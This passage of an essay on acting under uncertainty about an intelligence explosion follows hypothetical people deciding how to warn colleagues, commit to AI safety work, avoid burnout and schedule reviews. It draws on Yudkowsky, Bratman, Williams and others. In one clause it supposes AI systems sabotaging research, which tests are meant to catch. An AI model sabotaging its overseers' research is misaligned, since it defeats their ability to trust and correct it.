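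The strongest objection is that AI may speed up research for a while before bottlenecks stall progress. If Hannah raises this herself, her argument will be less dramatic. But if she doesn't, her colleague will probably hear it from somebody else eventually and wonder what else she left out.

For the third step, Hannah could ask for a rehearsal of treating patients while the computers are down. If the rehearsal costs $20,000 and would save $1 million in a real outage (both sums are invented), it is worth doing at any chance of an outage above 2%. A colleague who thinks the intelligence explosion is nonsense could still agree, because ordinary ransomware may well push the chance above 2%. Hannah should still mention that she thought of the rehearsal because of AI, since he may feel tricked if he finds out later. If she wanted him to leave his job and work on AI safety, the evidence would have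 to be far stronger, and he would need to be suited to the work.

### False certainty, missed dates and fear

Exaggerated confidence makes a speaker easy to refute. A listener can rebut the claim that AI will certainly kill everyone by describing one plausible way humanity might survive. If the speaker had instead put the chance at 3%, the same scenario might lower the estimate to 2%, which would still justify a great deal of public spending. Speakers also tend to drop conditions such as "if nobody slows development" as they repeat a claim, which turns a warning into an unconditional prediction.

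Even careful forecasters can lose credibility by naming a date. Hannah gives an intelligence explosion an 18% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If she tells her colleagues that it is coming in 2027, she has, by her own estimate, an 82% chance of being wrong, and they may not listen when she raises the subject again. She can instead say that 2027 will probably pass without one, and that if it does, she will lower her estimate for 2030 from 34% to about 19%. When the year ends, her colleagues can check whether she has done so.

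The most common mistake may be to frighten people without giving them anything to do. Coleman and his colleagues asked Americans how much various groups could reduce the risk of extinction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Someone who believes that only governments can help, and isn't told how to influence one, has good reason to avoid the subject. Hannah's colleague will be better off with a small job he can finish, such as writing the outage plan by March and sending it to the state health department, which could require every hospital to have one.

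## Whether it takes a commitment of its own

Hannah's colleague can finish an outage plan in a few weeks, but work on the intelligence explosion itself can last for decades with hardly any sign of whether it helps. Some people think ordinary concern for others, plus the right beliefs about AI, is enough to keep a person working on it. Others think that takes a commitment to this cause in particular.

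### The Singularitarian Principles

Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a commitment when he was twenty. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised 2001) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works to that end. An older definition had covered anyone who thought a singularity would happen. Yudkowsky also graded people's efforts. Helping when a chance came along counted for 25%, looking for chances for 50%, and planning and creating them for 80%. If every other Singularitarian died in an accident, the last one was supposed to carry on alone.

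He did not require a particular motive. A Singularitarian could be curious, religious or "in it for the godhood", as long as they were willing to share everyone else's fate and to count another person's success as their own. He compared this to being a libertarian, which requires supporting liberty for everybody, whatever the reason.

Yudkowsky also remarked that people's beliefs about what the singularity will be like shouldn't much affect what they do about it. Someone who expects only very fast economic growth and an end to hunger should reach about the same "rational distribution of efforts" as someone who expects the whole planet to become a computer. This is plausible if they all expect the same technology to do good, but it fails if one of them expects it to kill everyone, because that person will want to stop its development while the others are speeding it up.

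The best counterexample is Yudkowsky's own later change of position. In 2000 he thought humanity's best chance of survival was to reach the singularity as fast as possible, before somebody built weapons with nanotechnology. He now wants an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI. A change in his beliefs about superintelligence is enough to explain the reversal, so he could have cared about people equally at both times.

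His later essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument he relied on in 1997. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, no action is better than any other, so that case can't affect what to do. If it does, people have failed for 2,500 years to work out what it is, so they should build a superintelligence that can. He hadn't noticed that the argument assumes any mind clever enough to discover what is right would also do it. He also blames urgency. With so many lives at stake, he thought he had to press on with his best guess, and he later saw that having good reasons to hurry didn't make the guess correct.

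Other people have used "Singularitarian" differently. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word, Ray Kurzweil used it for his vision of technology improving the world, and some writers apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses it for a set of beliefs, including that artificial general intelligence could arrive within a few decades, would be very hard to control, and could turn out either very badly or very well. Hannah would count as a Singularitarian by that standard even if she never acted on those beliefs, but she wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's original standard, however hard she worked on safety, unless she also wanted somebody to build superintelligence.

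### Derived and basic concern

A *derived concern* is caring about something because of something else you care about, so the concern should fade if the link between the two fails. A *basic concern* is caring about something for its own sake. Hannah cares about her son for his own sake, but she cares about tests that catch AI systems sabotaging research only because a failure of those tests might kill him and many other people.

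If derived concern is enough, she needs no special attachment to AI. How much she does depends on her concern for people and her credences, and changes as the credences change. In *On caring*, Nate Soares explains how someone can act this way without strong feelings. He suggests that human sympathy suits a group of about 150 people and can't grow in proportion when billions are involved. His example is a student, Daniel, who would pay $3 to have one oiled seabird cleaned. Thousands of birds need cleaning after a spill, so he decides on reflection that helping them all is worth at least $50,000 to him. He then makes the same calculation for hunger, disease and the future of civilisation, and concludes that he can't spare even the $3, because other problems need it more.

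Daniel can easily shift his concern from one problem to another because he reached it by multiplying. But multiplying only works on someone who already cares a little about each stranger. *On ‘On Caring’* is a friendly reply from a reader who doesn't share many of Soares's intuitions and doubts that argument can change such deep values.

Yudkowsky (2008) argues for something stronger in *Something to Protect*. He argues that people master clear thinking only when something matters more to them than their pride, comfort or own life. For example, many people would rather save 400 people for certain than take a 90% chance of saving all 500. If their daughter is one of the 500 and they don't know whether she would be among the 400, they are more likely to notice that her chance of being saved is 80% with the first option and 90% with the second.

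He adds that nobody can pick such a cause the way they would pick a hobby. A commenter called Nominull asked what people without one should do. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't say from experience, because his own cause "just fell into my lap". Another reader, BenLowell, had been coming back to the essay for seven years and still had nothing to protect. If long work needs this kind of devotion, most people can't acquire it just by deciding to.

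Another commenter objected that people who value something above reason will drop reason when the two conflict. A third answered that you can't protect anything unless you face the facts about it. I think each is right about different facts. A father who is desperate to cure his daughter will quickly abandon a treatment that fails. He may find it much harder to accept that she was never ill and that he gave up his career for nothing. So devotion probably helps people change their methods but makes it harder for them to notice that the danger is smaller than they thought.

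Even Yudkowsky's concern about AI, however intense, derives from another goal. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, reproduces a summary of his 2009 post, according to which his cause is a much better future, rather than safe AI or the preservation of human values.

Some evidence suggests that belief alone often isn't enough. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, asks why many leading figures in the AI industry kept working towards more powerful systems soon after many of them had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium. One answer, from Soares and Yudkowsky's book, is incentives. But someone can sincerely want everyone to stop together and still refuse to stop alone. The example therefore shows that competition can override a belief, but not that a deeper commitment would have withstood it.

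### Bratman, Williams and Smith

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a commitment that settles what to do, not just a desire combined with a belief. A woman who intends to fly to Boston on Tuesday stops weighing whether to go, looks for a flight and turns down a dinner that evening. People need settled plans because they don't have time to reconsider everything every day, and because other people rely on them.

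This matters a lot when forecasts change as often as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026. If Hannah had switched fields each time, she would have spent the year preparing for work she never began.

Bratman thought that a settled intention affects when a person reopens a question, but doesn't make a bad idea good. Once they reopen the question, they should decide it on the merits. So Hannah can be firmly committed to a course of action even though her concern about AI derives entirely from other things she cares about. The argument that long work needs commitment is convincing, but it doesn't show that she must care about the intelligence explosion for its own sake.

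Bernard Williams thought people need more than a stable plan. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he described "ground projects", the deep commitments that give a person a reason to go on living, and thought it unreasonable to demand that anyone give these up whenever the general good requires it. In an earlier example, George is a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A weapons laboratory offers him a job, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Adding up the consequences favours accepting, but Williams thought this reasoning treats the convictions George lives by as one preference among many. A safety researcher offered a job at a company they think reckless faces much the same choice.

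Williams gives people a reason to have some project that they don't reassess every month. But the project needn't be AI, since bringing up a child or running a malaria programme can give a life purpose just as well. It also seems risky to rest one's reason for living on a forecast, because someone who then learns that their credence should fall from 20% to 1% has a strong motive to find fault with the evidence.

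Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families and friends. In his view, someone who cares about these things only out of a basic desire to do whatever is right has made a fetish of morality. A person who works on AI this year and pandemics the next, purely because each in turn is "the most important problem", could fit that description.

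The objection applies to derived concern only when that concern ultimately comes from a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Hannah's concern about AI comes from caring about her son and other people, so Smith would have no complaint about it. Even the desire to do the right thing seems less strange in someone who is unsure what is right. If Hannah can't tell how much future people matter, her affections won't settle it, and wanting to get the answer right is a good reason to keep thinking.

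### Two pieces of news and five years without any

Ravi is a hypothetical programmer who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030 at 20%. A year of his work on AI safety would do 100 units of good if the explosion comes and none if it doesn't, so he expects it to do 20. His old job did half a unit a year. He has moved cities and works most weekends.

He then learns that his credence should be 1%. A year of his work is now worth 1 unit. That is still twice as much as his old job, so he should stay for the time being, but it no longer justifies working weekends. If his concern is derived, he can see this at once. Basic concern doesn't strictly prevent him from seeing it either, because people can care about something for its own sake and still consider the odds. Parents love their children for their own sake, yet they don't take precautions against every very unlikely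 danger. The difficulty would be that 1% is painful to accept after what he has already given up.

Next he learns that he could do 4 units of good a year by working on engineered pandemics. This is a reason to switch if he cares about AI because he cares about people, but not if he cares about AI for its own sake, since pandemics, however bad, are not what he cares about. In that case he would stay, and the world would lose 3 units a year. Basic concern fails more clearly here than in the case of the lower credence.

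Suppose he switches and helps to run an early-warning system, and for five years no outbreak comes and nobody thanks him. He should ask how likely five years without an outbreak were, given his original estimate. If he put the chance of a major outbreak at 1% a year, they were 95% likely, and he has learned almost nothing from them. If he put it at 30%, they were only 17% likely, and he should think hard about whether he exaggerated the danger.

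On the 1% estimate his reasons are as good as ever, but he may be tired of the job. Derived concern is weakest here. It should stay constant while the evidence does, but a bored man can always find a clever article on why the risk is negligible, and believing it would let him stop. A person devoted to the cause would probably carry on more easily. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he didn't expect to learn whether he had succeeded for at least another ten years. Thirteen years later a reader asked what the feedback was, and another has since replied that it was not good.

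Ravi doesn't need that kind of devotion, though. A plan of the sort Bratman describes, made while he was thinking clearly, would get him through the quiet years, and it would not have stopped him from leaving AI work to work on pandemics.

### Identity and insularity

Yudkowsky openly wanted to create an identity. His principles were meant partly to make the community more cohesive, strengthen people's commitments, and let people say "Singularitarians believe" this or that. He admitted that he might be a fanatic but intended not to be a stupid one. His safeguards were that nobody had authority over anybody else and that anyone could reject a principle without losing their standing.

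The same document shows how an identity can outlast the reason for it. He wrote that he had joined the cause to heal the planet, at a time when 150,000 people died every day. Yet he also suggested that a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Someone who cared about the singularity only for the sake of those 150,000 people would have dropped the goal if it was certain to exterminate humanity.

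Critics have called the movement a religion, or "the rapture of the nerds". An earlier version of the Alignment Forum's entry reports the usual reply, that members have no dogma or holy book and that unbelievers suffer no penalty. There is no formal penalty, but a researcher whose salary, friends and partner all come from the field stands to lose a lot by deciding that the danger is 1%, even if nobody punishes them for it. Outsiders who say the danger is small have a similar problem if their reputation rests on scepticism.

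In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes Yudkowsky dismissing critics who think AI is stalling. Yudkowsky said he'd had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn", which Newport takes to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. Newport warns readers not to "mistake conviction for correctness". The advice is good, though later events have counted against the claim that progress was stalling.

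Hannah can protect herself fairly easily by keeping some friends who don't work on AI and some skills that another field would pay for. Her job at the hospitals gives her both. She could then lower her credence without losing all her friends and her livelihood.

### Exhaustion and fatalism

The possibility that the explosion is three years away is not enough reason to treat every week as an emergency. Suppose someone who works flat out produces 1.5 units of useful work a year but burns out permanently after three years, for a total of 4.5. At a steady pace, they would produce 1 unit a year, for a total of 4 if the explosion comes after four years and 20 if it comes after twenty. If those are the two possible dates, working flat out makes sense only if you are about 97% sure of the early one. If work before an early explosion does five times as much good, you would still have to be 86% sure.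 Hannah's fastest mixture gives 57% by the end of 2030, which is below both thresholds.

(A short sprint before a real deadline, with a rest afterwards, is a different matter. The sums apply to people who can't stop.)

The best studies of exhaustion concern activists for other causes. For *Frayed All Over the Edges* (2015), Paul Gorski and Cher Chen interviewed activists in social justice education who had burned out, many of whom described a culture of self-sacrifice in which it was hard to admit to being tired. *Passion for a Cause* (2016), by Ariane St-Louis and colleagues, found that people whose devotion to a cause felt beyond their control tended to neglect themselves and get injured more often, while people who kept it in balance with the rest of their lives were more satisfied with the work. These studies can't prove that these attitudes cause the harm, and people who fear extinction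 may differ from other activists. But they don't support the idea that suffering for a cause is a sign of serving it well.

Despair is the other danger. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *MIRI announces new “Death With Dignity” strategy*. He left it unclear how much of the post was an April Fools' joke. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI and that people should therefore aim to die with more dignity. He measured dignity by how much they raised the logarithm of the odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount. A researcher who expects to fail can still make progress by this measure, which gives them a reason to work.

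The measure is a misleading guide to what to work on. Doubling the odds of survival from a 0.1% chance raises it to about 0.2%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Doubling them from a 20% chance raises it to 33%, a gain of 13 points. Both earn the same dignity, but the second saves about 130 times as many lives in expectation. Someone unsure which situation they are in should give most of their attention to the more hopeful one, since their work could achieve much more there.

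Jeffrey Ladish made a related criticism a few days later in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In a card game, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player plays as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this a healthier way to think than preparing to lose well. Yudkowsky had already objected to a similar approach in his post, arguing that people who allow themselves one hopeful assumption tend to add more, until they are planning for a world they don't live in. If a plan needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, the chance of getting all three is only 0.8%.

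Both warnings seem sound, and the way to heed both is to write down each hopeful assumption with its probability. Fatalism is a mistake on either view, because Hannah's work might lower the risk even if disaster is 99% likely.

### A plan with dates for review

The middle course is to commit to a plan for a fixed period and decide in advance when to reconsider it. Reviewing too often wastes time and reopens settled questions on bad days. Reviewing too rarely leaves a person working on the wrong problem. If a review costs *c* years of work, news that should change the plan has a yearly chance *h* of arriving, and each year on the wrong plan wastes a fraction *L* of what the person could have achieved, then reviewing every *T* years costs about this much per year:

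c/T + hLT/2

The second term is divided by 2 because news arrives, on average, halfway between reviews. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/hL). For Ravi, a careful review takes two weeks (*c* = 0.04), and staying on AI when pandemics were worth four times as much would waste three-quarters of each year (*L* = 0.75). He should review about every nine months if he gives such news a 20% chance each year (*h* = 0.2), or about every eighteen months if he gives it 5%. An annual review is close enough to both.

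Between reviews, Ravi can ignore most news and reopen the question only if one of the signs he listed beforehand appears. This also makes Karnofsky's vigilance less tiring, because Ravi doesn't have to decide whether each new announcement changes his life. The plan should name the aim as well as the steps. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing about the future it described, but a later note says that much of the document became obsolete once he had a research institute in July 2000. He kept the aim and changed the steps, but a few years later he found that the aim needed changing too, so Ravi's review has to cover both.

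Some rules should be exempt from the review. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argues that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake. This matters especially for people who believe that the future of humanity is at stake. If they weigh the harm of a terrible act against trillions of lives, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right will seem to justify it. They therefore have to rule the act out before calculating, because allowing for error within the calculation isn't enough.

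Hannah's one-page plan is to move her $4,000 donation from malaria nets to AI safety, read for three hours a week, and start on one robust action by the end of 2027. She will review the plan each January with a friend who doubts the whole idea. If her estimate for 2030 has fallen below 5%, she will move the donation back to malaria nets.
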